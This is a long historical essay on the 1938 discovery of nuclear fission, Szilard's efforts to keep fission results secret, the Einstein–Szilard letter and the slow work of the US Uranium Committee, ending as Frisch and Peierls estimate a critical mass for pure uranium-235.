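# The discovery of fission, the Einstein–Szilard letter and the start of the Allied atomic bomb effort

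## The discovery of fission and the attempt to keep its consequences secret

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two lighter nuclei, which releases a large amount of energy. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first clear evidence of fission in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began. Within weeks physicists saw that it might power engines or bombs, and several who had fled Nazi Germany and its allies feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Refugee physicists gave three warnings between 1939 and 1941. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, asked fellow scientists to stop publishing about fission. He and Albert Einstein then wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt. In Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained to the British government how a bomb could work. The Manhattan Project had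 its origins in these years and built the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Historians disagree about how much the project owed to each warning. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the episode as both a model and a cautionary tale.

### The discovery

Uranium is element 92, so its nucleus holds 92 protons. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons, the uncharged particles James Chadwick had discovered two years earlier, and obtained several new radioactive substances. Fermi took some of them for elements heavier than uranium. This was a reasonable guess, because every nuclear reaction then known added or removed only a particle or two, so the products should have been close to uranium in the periodic table. In Berlin, Hahn, Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner published a dozen papers supporting the same idea,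 as Shifman recounts in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). By the summer of 1938 Hahn was also finding products that behaved like radium, element 88, which was already hard to explain.

Radium and barium are in the same column of the periodic table and behave alike, so chemists used barium to carry traces of radium out of a solution and then separated the two. In December Hahn and Strassmann tried this on their irradiated uranium, but the radioactive substance stayed with the barium every time. It was itself barium, element 56, which has little more than half as many protons as uranium.

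Meitner, an Austrian of Jewish descent, had fled Germany that summer and was living in Sweden. Hahn wrote to her on 19 December. She was spending Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. According to Stuewer's *The Meitner-Frisch Interpretation of Nuclear Fission*, they found the answer on a hike in the snow. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while its positively charged protons repel one another. In a nucleus as big as uranium's, the two effects nearly cancel, so an extra neutron can set the drop wobbling until it stretches and forms a waist. The repulsion then drives the halves apart.

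They put the energy of the split at about 200 million electronvolts (MeV). Frisch (1939) explained in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* that two estimates gave this figure, one from the mass that disappears in the split and the other from the electrical repulsion between the fragments. Modern values agree. In *Nuclear fission*, Mumpower (2026) gives the gain in binding energy as roughly 0.9 MeV for each of the 236 protons and neutrons, or a little over 200 MeV in total. By comparison, burning a molecule of fuel yields a few electronvolts.

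Back in Copenhagen, Frisch detected the fragments with a simple ionisation chamber and borrowed the word "fission" from biologists, who used it for cell division. In an account that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Frisch recalled that when Bohr heard the explanation, he struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have been!" Bohr was about to sail for New York and took the news with him.

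### Chain reactions, and why most physicists doubted a bomb

The split of one nucleus releases about $3.2 \times 10^{-11}$ joules, far too little to notice. A kilogram of uranium-235, however, contains about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ nuclei. If all of them split, the total is

$$2.6 \times 10^{24} \times 3.2 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{J} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{J}.$$

A ton of TNT releases about $4.2 \times 10^{9}$ joules, so the kilogram of uranium releases as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. If a single neutron splits one nucleus and each split leads to two more, it takes only 80 doublings to split about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ nuclei, which is nearly the whole kilogram. About $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ of these split in the last generation, which therefore releases half of the energy.

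Splitting a nucleus takes a neutron, so the process can continue only if fission itself releases neutrons. Physicists called these secondary neutrons, and in January 1939 nobody knew whether there were any, or how many. In a chain reaction, each fission causes on average at least one more. This requires more than one secondary neutron per fission, because some never cause another fission. The true average is about 2.5.

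Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium. Doubling the width of a lump gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so the share that escapes falls as the lump grows. If the lump is too small, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to sustain itself. The smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass.

Other neutrons are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, and Bohr argued in early 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes two ways round the problem. Engineers could separate out the U-235, but the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%, and nobody had separated the isotopes of a heavy element on a large scale. Or they could slow the neutrons with a moderator, a light material that absorbs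 few of them. A U-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to be split by a slow neutron as a U-238 nucleus is to absorb one. Even with U-235 at 0.7%, slow neutrons in natural uranium are therefore about 1.4 times as likely to cause fission as to be absorbed by U-238. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to serve as the moderator, but heavy water (made with a heavier form of hydrogen) works, and so does graphite if it is pure enough.

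A moderated pile of natural uranium makes a reactor, but its reaction is far too slow for a bomb. Bohr argued that an explosive reaction driven by slow neutrons would shut itself down, because at a few thousand degrees the moderator would be too hot to slow neutrons any longer (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, 2026). In 1939 almost everyone who imagined a uranium bomb thought of tons of natural uranium. The sceptics were right that this would not work as a weapon, but they had not seriously considered a bomb of nearly pure U-235. Plutonium, the other material that works, was still undiscovered.

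### Szilard's appeal to other scientists

Szilard had been looking for a reaction like fission for five years. In 1933, soon after arriving in England from Germany, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one that struck it, the reaction would sustain itself. He filed a British patent on the idea in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret, warning of "explosive bodies … very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown in secret, but Szilard mainly wanted officials to take an interest. In 1935 he suggested to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

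This failed. The fullest account of the secrecy campaign is *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian of physics Spencer Weart. He found that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money, and disliked secrecy on principle. They had some reason to doubt the physics. As the historian Alex Wellerstein says in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Szilard knew of no nuclear reaction that would do what his patent required, and no experiment supported his speculations. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", which seems fair for 1934. After the discovery of fission, Szilard's early work on the idea put him ahead of nearly everybody.

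In January 1939 Szilard was in New York, unemployed and talking to the physicists at Columbia University. Fermi had arrived at Columbia about three weeks before the news of fission. He had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife. When Szilard approached him about keeping fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later said that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

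On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group, which included Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, was the strongest in the field in France. He warned that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and extremely dangerous bombs might follow, and suggested that scientists should perhaps keep the matter out of print. But he added that nothing was settled, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

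The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, which was what mattered. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to withhold his results, since Columbia could read French findings without revealing its own.

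On 31 March, Szilard and his friends sent a telegram to Paris proposing that scientists submit papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, signed the telegram. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promptly promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed, and Szilard and his friends brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted both that a bomb was possible and that anyone could hide the results from military experts.

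Joliot refused. The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and on 7 April that he would publish. Weart reconstructs their reasons from later recollections:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they could tell, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.
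- If rivals published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.
- They assumed that Germany and the Soviet Union would get hold of the manuscripts, and that scientists there knew the importance of chain reactions already.

They also thought the news was out, because an American press agency, Science Service, had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had found the crucial neutrons in February. The group had seen only delayed neutrons, which were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, but this had no effect.

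Only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were racing to count secondary neutrons, but the French believed that laboratories everywhere were. A pact between the two groups might have held for a while. Joliot's team did not regard a bomb as pure fantasy. In May 1939, as Popp and his co-authors note, the team filed a patent on explosive charges that included the sound idea of keeping the material in pieces below the critical mass until detonation.

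### What the French papers set off

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was about one too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Columbia had already stopped delaying publication of its own results. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about very powerful explosives. The French estimate may also have prompted letters that Soviet physicists sent to their Academy of Sciences around this time. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort at secrecy "failed disastrously" after coming very close to success.

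That may overstate the April paper's influence. Reed traces Joos's letter to a talk on fission that a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, gave at Göttingen. Harteck and Groth wrote on 24 April, only two days after the issue appeared, and the existence of secondary neutrons had been public since March. German physicists already knew about fission, which had been discovered in Berlin. Silence in Paris and New York would probably have delayed German work by months, and a much longer delay seems unlikely.

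When war came in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States did not. In February 1940 Szilard, acting on his own, sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the journal not to print it. In April he asked the Uranium Committee, which the US government had set up the previous October, for help keeping fission research secret. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that U-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

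On 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had described but had not connected it with bombs. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just joined a National Research Council committee on publications, began writing to journal editors on his own initiative to propose a plan much like Szilard's of 1939. Physicists would submit their fission papers, Breit's group would decide which ones could appear, and those whose papers were withheld would get credit later. France was collapsing, and people who would have objected six months earlier agreed. Within weeks American physicists had imposed censorship on their whole field, with no government involvement. Wellerstein regards this as Szilard's most important contribution,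 since the wartime system of official secrecy grew out of it.

German scientists read the Berkeley letter, and Popp and colleagues argue that anyone who knew the theory of fission could have inferred from it that a reactor would breed bomb material. Yet they find that this leak had no effect on the practical work of the German uranium project, even though the German army's review of February 1942 discussed the new material's prospects at length.

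### The graphite episode

The best-known argument that secrecy changed the war concerns graphite. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons. They found a cross section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is $10^{-27}$ square centimetres), low enough for a graphite reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi, in Szilard's words, "really lost his temper", but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side and the number stayed secret.

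In Heidelberg, in January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement. They built a sphere of graphite blocks 110 cm across, from the purest material that Siemens made in quantity, put a neutron source at the centre and lowered the sphere into water. From the density of neutrons at different depths they worked out the diffusion length $L$, a measure of how far slow neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. It was 36 cm. Werner Heisenberg's theoretical value for carbon implied 61 cm. The absorption cross section follows from

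$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume and $\sigma_s$ the cross section for scattering. This gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To allow for impurities they burned some of it, measured the absorption of the ash, and subtracted that, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would stop working at 7.8. Bothe and Jensen concluded that carbon was hardly usable unless someone first enriched the uranium, and the Germans staked their reactor on heavy water, of which they never had enough.

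In the usual account, Bothe made a mistake that went uncorrected because Fermi did not publish his own figure. Heisenberg said in 1967 that air between the blocks had spoiled Bothe's experiment. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has since used the story to argue for secrecy in AI laboratories.

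*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) returns to the German reports and disputes nearly all of this. Air was not the problem, because a gap of just 1% would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns. Bothe did use a scattering value that was about a fifth too low, but so did Fermi. With modern values, Bothe's data give 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, and so does a simulation using the boron content that Hanle later measured in it, about seven atoms per million. Bothe had therefore measured his graphite well. His mistake was to blame the carbon instead of boron, a strong neutron absorber. Much of the boron had escaped as vapour when he burned the sample, by a mechanism that nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

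The same month, Fermi burned some American graphite and found less than half the boron he expected. Szilard guessed that the rest had evaporated, but Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, the company that had analysed the graphite for him, replied that any such loss would be small. Fermi's encouraging figure of 3.0 was probably a lucky result of errors in his method, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. (The modern value is about 3.2.) The Americans got graphite pure enough to use because of an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which a small company called Speer was already using. Physicists visited the firm in the winter of 1941–42, and by May 1942 a test pile of its graphite came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind.

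Popp and colleagues, including Reed, now call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", although Reed had still described it as an experimental error in 2020. They add that heavy water had its own advantages. The world's only large heavy-water plant was in occupied Norway, where Germany did not pay for deliveries, and a heavy-water reactor would be more compact, which suited a navy interested in submarines. Their dates seem inconsistent, however, because they place the army's choice of heavy water in May 1940 but also say it rested on Bothe's result of January 1941.

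How much Fermi's silence mattered depends on what the Germans could have done with his figure for neutron absorption in carbon. It matched the value Heisenberg had already assumed, so it would have suggested that impurities explained Bothe's higher measurement. Hanle drew their attention to impurities anyway in April 1941. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron and accepted that carbon itself probably absorbed less than Bothe had found, but rejected graphite on the ground that further purification was practically impossible. If Fermi had published the figure in the summer of 1940, the Germans would have seen it while Bothe was still hopeful about carbon and after Joos had found that charred sugar contained almost no boron. They might then have looked for purer material. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that his firm could have supplied purer graphite if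 anyone had asked, but Park and colleagues think he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which do not remove boron.

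## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the Uranium Committee

While Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet about fission, he and his friends were trying to interest the US government in it. They began in March 1939, as soon as the Columbia experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told Szilard, Fermi and Pegram that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone. They chose to approach the Navy, and according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official history of the bomb project, Pegram telephoned the Navy Department to arrange a meeting. On 17 March Fermi explained to naval officers in Washington that chain reactions might provide power or bombs.

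Little came of the meeting with the Navy. Smyth records only that the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed. Reed says the officers contributed $1,500 to Fermi's research, though Szilard believed the approach had produced nothing. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser at the meeting, rang a colleague to ask who this man Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard himself asked Gunn for money. Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way of supporting such work but would like to hear of any results.

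### From Belgian uranium to a letter to the president

That spring Szilard, Fermi and Anderson had tried water as a moderator and thought it would work, until the physicist George Placzek showed them their mistake. In early July Szilard calculated that graphite looked much more promising, which gave him a new reason for urgency. He sent Fermi four letters in nine days, urging him to skip the detailed measurements and pile up enough graphite and uranium to start a chain reaction. Fermi, who was away for the summer, replied coolly. He had worked out the case of a uniform mixture of uranium and carbon, which would succeed only if carbon absorbed extremely few neutrons. Szilard was sure Fermi knew that separate lumps of uranium set in graphite would work better, and decided that Fermi wasn't taking the problem seriously. Pegram replied that he thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn.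 Szilard later gave these two replies as his reasons for going to the government without Fermi or Columbia.

Szilard and Wigner feared that Belgium might sell Germany uranium from the Belgian Congo, the most important source of the ore. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so in July the two men drove out to Long Island, where Einstein was on holiday. They couldn't find his cottage and were about to give up when a boy of seven or eight showed them the way.

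Einstein had not heard of the possibility of a chain reaction, but he saw the implications at once. He was reluctant to write to the queen and offered to write to a Belgian official instead. Szilard remembered the official as a cabinet minister, but the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) identifies him as the ambassador. Einstein dictated a draft in German to Wigner, according to Not Even Past's *The "Einstein Letter"*. Wigner wanted to send the State Department a copy and give it two weeks to object. Szilard later said this showed how "green" they were.

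Uneasy about the plan, Szilard consulted Gustav Stolper, an economist and former member of the German parliament who was now a refugee in New York. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him to bypass the government departments and offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt in person. On 30 July Szilard went back to Long Island, this time with Teller driving. He then sent Einstein a short version and a long one, because none of them knew how much a president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939, and Sachs had it by 15 August, along with a technical memorandum by Szilard.

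According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein knew little of the nuclear physics but was "deeply involved" in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to Roosevelt.

War broke out on 1 September, and Sachs could not get an appointment with Roosevelt. Szilard, Wigner and Teller agreed to give him two more weeks, and he saw the president on 11 October. He presented his own summary, starting with power and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt is supposed to have replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and to have told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action.

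### What Einstein told Roosevelt

*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reproduces the full letter, which is less than two pages long. Einstein wrote that work by Joliot, Fermi and Szilard had made it probable that a chain reaction "may become possible" in a large mass of uranium. In the next sentence he called it "almost certain" that this could happen in the immediate future. Twelve weeks later, Szilard (1939) was more careful. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, he told officials that nobody could yet forecast success "with any degree of assurance", because nobody knew accurately how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. No American experiment in between had made the prospects worse, so the letter had overstated the case for a reactor.

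Einstein called it "conceivable – though much less certain" that a chain reaction would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He wrote that a single bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the surrounding territory, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. He and Szilard were roughly right about the damage but overestimated the bomb's size because they were picturing tons of natural uranium. In 1945 an aircraft carried a bomb that used about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium.

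Einstein offered little evidence about Germany in the letter's last paragraph, and he did not claim that it was building a bomb. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He suggested that this might be because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating some of the American work.

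Einstein's requests were modest. He proposed that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep in touch with the physicists working on chain reactions. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, especially on securing uranium ore for the United States. The appointee would also speed up the experiments, which were then running on university budgets, by raising money from private donors and perhaps borrowing equipment from industrial laboratories.

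Einstein's letter did not ask for a weapons programme, nor did it directly ask for government money. Later summaries often greatly overstate his request. Lipscombe (2019), in the *Time* article *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, writes that Einstein urged the United States to stockpile ore "and begin work on its own atomic weapons". The claim about ore is roughly right, but the letter does not urge work on weapons. Szilard likewise recalled that he and his friends wanted the government's blessing, which they expected would help them raise money from foundations.

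### How well the fear matched the facts

German officials had been discussing uranium for three months when Einstein signed. Joos's April letter had reached Abraham Esau, who headed the physics section of the Reich Research Council. On 29 April Esau held a conference in Berlin that recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export, as Reed recounts. The halt in Czech sales fits this recommendation, so Einstein was citing real evidence of German interest. The letter from Harteck and Groth had gone to the army, which gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, a physicist who worked on explosives. Weizsäcker's family connection played no part in either approach, although he later joined the project and in 1940 thought of using element 93, made from uranium, in a bomb.

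Within days of the outbreak of war, the German army told Esau to stop his work and took the uranium oxide he had collected. On 16 September it convened leading nuclear physicists and chemists, including Hahn and Bothe. Several doubted that a chain reaction was possible with so little U-235 in natural uranium, but the army went ahead and recruited Heisenberg to work on the theory. By a second meeting ten days later, he had realised that a moderator might make a reactor possible and that separated U-235 might make an explosive. The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, whose Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for America in January 1940. At this stage the Germans were better organised than the Americans.

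By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle, using separated uranium or plutonium from a reactor, but that either route would take many years, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). In early December 1941, with the German advance stalling outside Moscow and the economy under strain, the army's head of research, Erich Schumann, wrote to the institutes that uranium work had to be certain of an application "in the foreseeable future". A conference on 16 December decided to cut the army's funding sharply and return control to the Reich Research Council, and the army withdrew early in 1942.

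The German army had already given up on an industrial effort when Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the munitions minister, in June 1942, although popular accounts tend to date the decision to that meeting. Heisenberg advised that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale, and Speer approved only some building work, including a bunker for a large reactor. In conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded in 1945, Heisenberg called the spring of 1942 the turning point because large funds first became available then. But he added that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

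Historians disagree about how hard German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker, the leading historian of the subject, concludes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that the state never attempted an industrial programme, but that the scientists made as much progress towards a bomb as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues reply that a German bomb programme never started. The army's technical review of February 1942 contains no work on how fast neutrons would make U-235 explode, as they do in a bomb, and Heisenberg gave nuclear explosives half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the scientists did all they could towards a weapon. Both sides agree that the effort stayed small. Its budget was about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

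The émigrés could have known hardly any of this in the summer of 1939, when the army project did not yet exist. They knew that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and that Germany still had excellent physicists, now controlled the Czech mines, and had stopped selling the ore. Their suspicion was reasonable on that evidence, and it is not absurd in hindsight. Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a determined programme begun by about mid-1940 might, with a great deal of luck, have produced a few plutonium bombs.

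They did not learn of the decision of 1942 either. In Britain, Peierls read the German physics journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. He and a colleague, Klaus Fuchs, also expressed little alarm in a survey they wrote in August 1942. But Fuchs had warned that one German paper might be a "blind", and in March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory, had the same worry about another. Byers (2002) writes in *Fermi and Szilard* that by the winter of 1943–44 intelligence sources had no evidence of a German bomb project. The Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, provided firmer knowledge. It seized Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg in late November 1944 and reached the last German reactor in April 1945. It found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

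### The Uranium Committee at work

Roosevelt responded by appointing an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the other members were Colonel Keith Adamson of Army Ordnance and Commander Gilbert Hoover of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Sachs, Szilard, Wigner, Teller and two other scientists attended its first meeting on 21 October 1939. Fermi stayed away because of a dispute with the Navy Department, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Teller represented him.

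Money came up by accident, when Teller passed on the opinion of Merle Tuve, a Carnegie Institution physicist who was absent, that it would be unwise to spend more than $15,000 on the research. Adamson asked how much the physicists needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with some further experiments. Adamson responded with a long speech. He told them it was naive to think that a new explosive could make much difference to defence, since it usually took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and troop morale won wars in the end. Wigner politely remarked that in that case the army's budget might be due for a cut. Adamson answered, "Well, as far as those $2,000 are concerned, you can have it."

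The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. It named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy then provided $6,000, but Briggs did not report the transfer until 20 February 1940. The $6,000 was enough for the graphite, but the oxide would have cost about $250,000 at the price Szilard had quoted, $2.50 a pound.

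Meanwhile the physicists at Columbia heard nothing. Fermi saw no reason to start before the graphite arrived, so he worked on cosmic rays. Szilard had already asked Union Carbide and Carbon to lend him some graphite, but its research director said he could not gamble with the stockholders' money. Early in 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot's group on uranium and water, and inferred that the system came so close to a chain reaction that one should work with graphite. When he asked Fermi about the paper over lunch, Fermi said he did not think much of it.

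Szilard visited Einstein again and proposed using his own unpublished reactor paper to press the government. He would let the *Physical Review* print it unless the government acted and asked him to withhold it. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Sachs, who forwarded the letter to Roosevelt. (Some collections wrongly list it as a letter to the president.) Einstein mentioned the paper and reported that German uranium research had become very secret and that the German government had taken over the Institute for Physics and sent its director away. This was correct, but he believed that Weizsäcker was in charge, when the army had installed Diebner.

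Roosevelt asked for another meeting. Briggs was already planning one at the Navy's suggestion, and told Sachs that he would leave out Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret. Sachs was furious, and Szilard and Fermi eventually attended the meeting on 27 April. By then experimenters had confirmed that slow neutrons split only U-235, and the news from Berlin had made everyone more anxious. But the committee made no definite recommendation, because Columbia was about to finish measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons.

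The result in May was encouraging. On 15 June a special advisory group of scientists recommended about $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for a pile one-fifth to one-quarter of the estimated critical size. Szilard recalled that Briggs opened this meeting by announcing he would dissolve the group afterwards. In Szilard's account, the concern was that if the government spent heavily and no chain reaction followed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward if the advice had come from people who were not "American citizens of long standing". Fermi and Szilard weren't citizens, and Wigner had only recently become one. Wigner wrote to Briggs that he would gladly help with any defence work except uranium.

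Later that month Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, and placed the Uranium Committee under it. Briggs remained chairman. The new members were all scientists, but they did not include Szilard, Fermi, Wigner or Teller. The first NDRC contract gave Columbia $40,000 from 1 November 1940. Until then the government had spent only about $3,200 of the original $6,000 on graphite and cadmium.

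### Szilard's complaint and the case for caution

Szilard later called it "an incredible fact" that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. He also complained of a six-month standstill after the June 1940 meeting, though the Columbia contract began four and a half months after it.

The best defence of the committee is the memorandum that Szilard gave Briggs in October 1939. He estimated that a full-scale experiment would take about 100 tons of graphite, worth at least $33,000, and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, worth up to $100,000. The experiment would fail if carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so he advised that nobody need spend anything on it until someone had measured the absorption. He also did not recommend that the government commit money to buying ore yet. The committee followed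 his advice closely when it decided to pay for the measurement and wait for the result. He wanted it to fund a reactor, since neither the committee nor Szilard and his colleagues had a workable idea for a bomb.

Szilard and the committee disagreed about what to do if smaller experiments gave unclear results. Szilard wanted the large experiment to go ahead unless the smaller ones had practically ruled out success. He argued that even a failure would be useful, because it would show that other countries could not easily achieve a chain reaction either. He also wanted preparations to begin at once, for example by finding companies willing to lend the materials. The committee preferred to see evidence of success before doing much.

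That was a reasonable way to treat a $130,000 experiment in 1939. It doesn't explain why $2,000 worth of graphite, which everyone agreed was the next step, took until the spring to arrive. If the money had come promptly, Fermi could probably have measured carbon's neutron absorption that winter. After May 1940 the committee had the encouraging result it had been waiting for, and the delay until November was due more to reorganisation and unease about foreigners than to physics.

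### Einstein's regret

Einstein took no part in the bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was refused a security clearance in 1940 because of his pacifism. In March 1945 he signed one more letter to Roosevelt, asking him to hear Szilard's views on policy. Einstein admitted that he did not know what those views were, because the secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him. Roosevelt died before the letter reached him.

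In 1947 *Newsweek* ran an article about Einstein under the headline "The Man Who Started It All". Lipscombe, who co-wrote a biography of Einstein, quotes him as telling the magazine that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in making an atomic bomb, he "would never have lifted a finger". Einstein made the same remark on several other occasions, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007). His regret depended on something he could not have known when he signed the letter.

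## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD Report

In early 1940 the physicists advising Washington were still trying to find out whether natural uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, while Otto Frisch, in Birmingham, was thinking about pure U-235. Frisch had moved there from Copenhagen the previous summer, when Marcus Oliphant, the Australian head of the physics department, offered him a lectureship. Around February he asked a colleague, Rudolf Peierls, what would happen if somebody had a large piece of pure U-235.

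Peierls, a theoretical physicist from Berlin and also a Jewish refugee, already had most of what they needed for an answer. The previous autumn he had published a formula for the critical mass of a pure fissile material in which fast neutrons, straight from fission, sustain the reaction. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Peierls had put no numbers into the formula because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. He and Frisch now put in their own estimates.

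### From tons to kilograms

Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. The modern value for a bare sphere of pure U-235 is about 46 kilograms. Their figure was too low because they overestimated how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus. Since the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, their error was a factor of 77 in mass but only about four in radius.

Even an estimate of 46 kilograms would have been startling in 1940, because the earliest estimates called for many tons of natural uranium (Sood, Forster and colleagues, *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos*, 2021). An aircraft could carry 46 kilograms of uranium as easily as 600 grams. Bohr's objection to slow-neutron bombs also did not apply to a bomb of pure U-235, because it needed no moderator.

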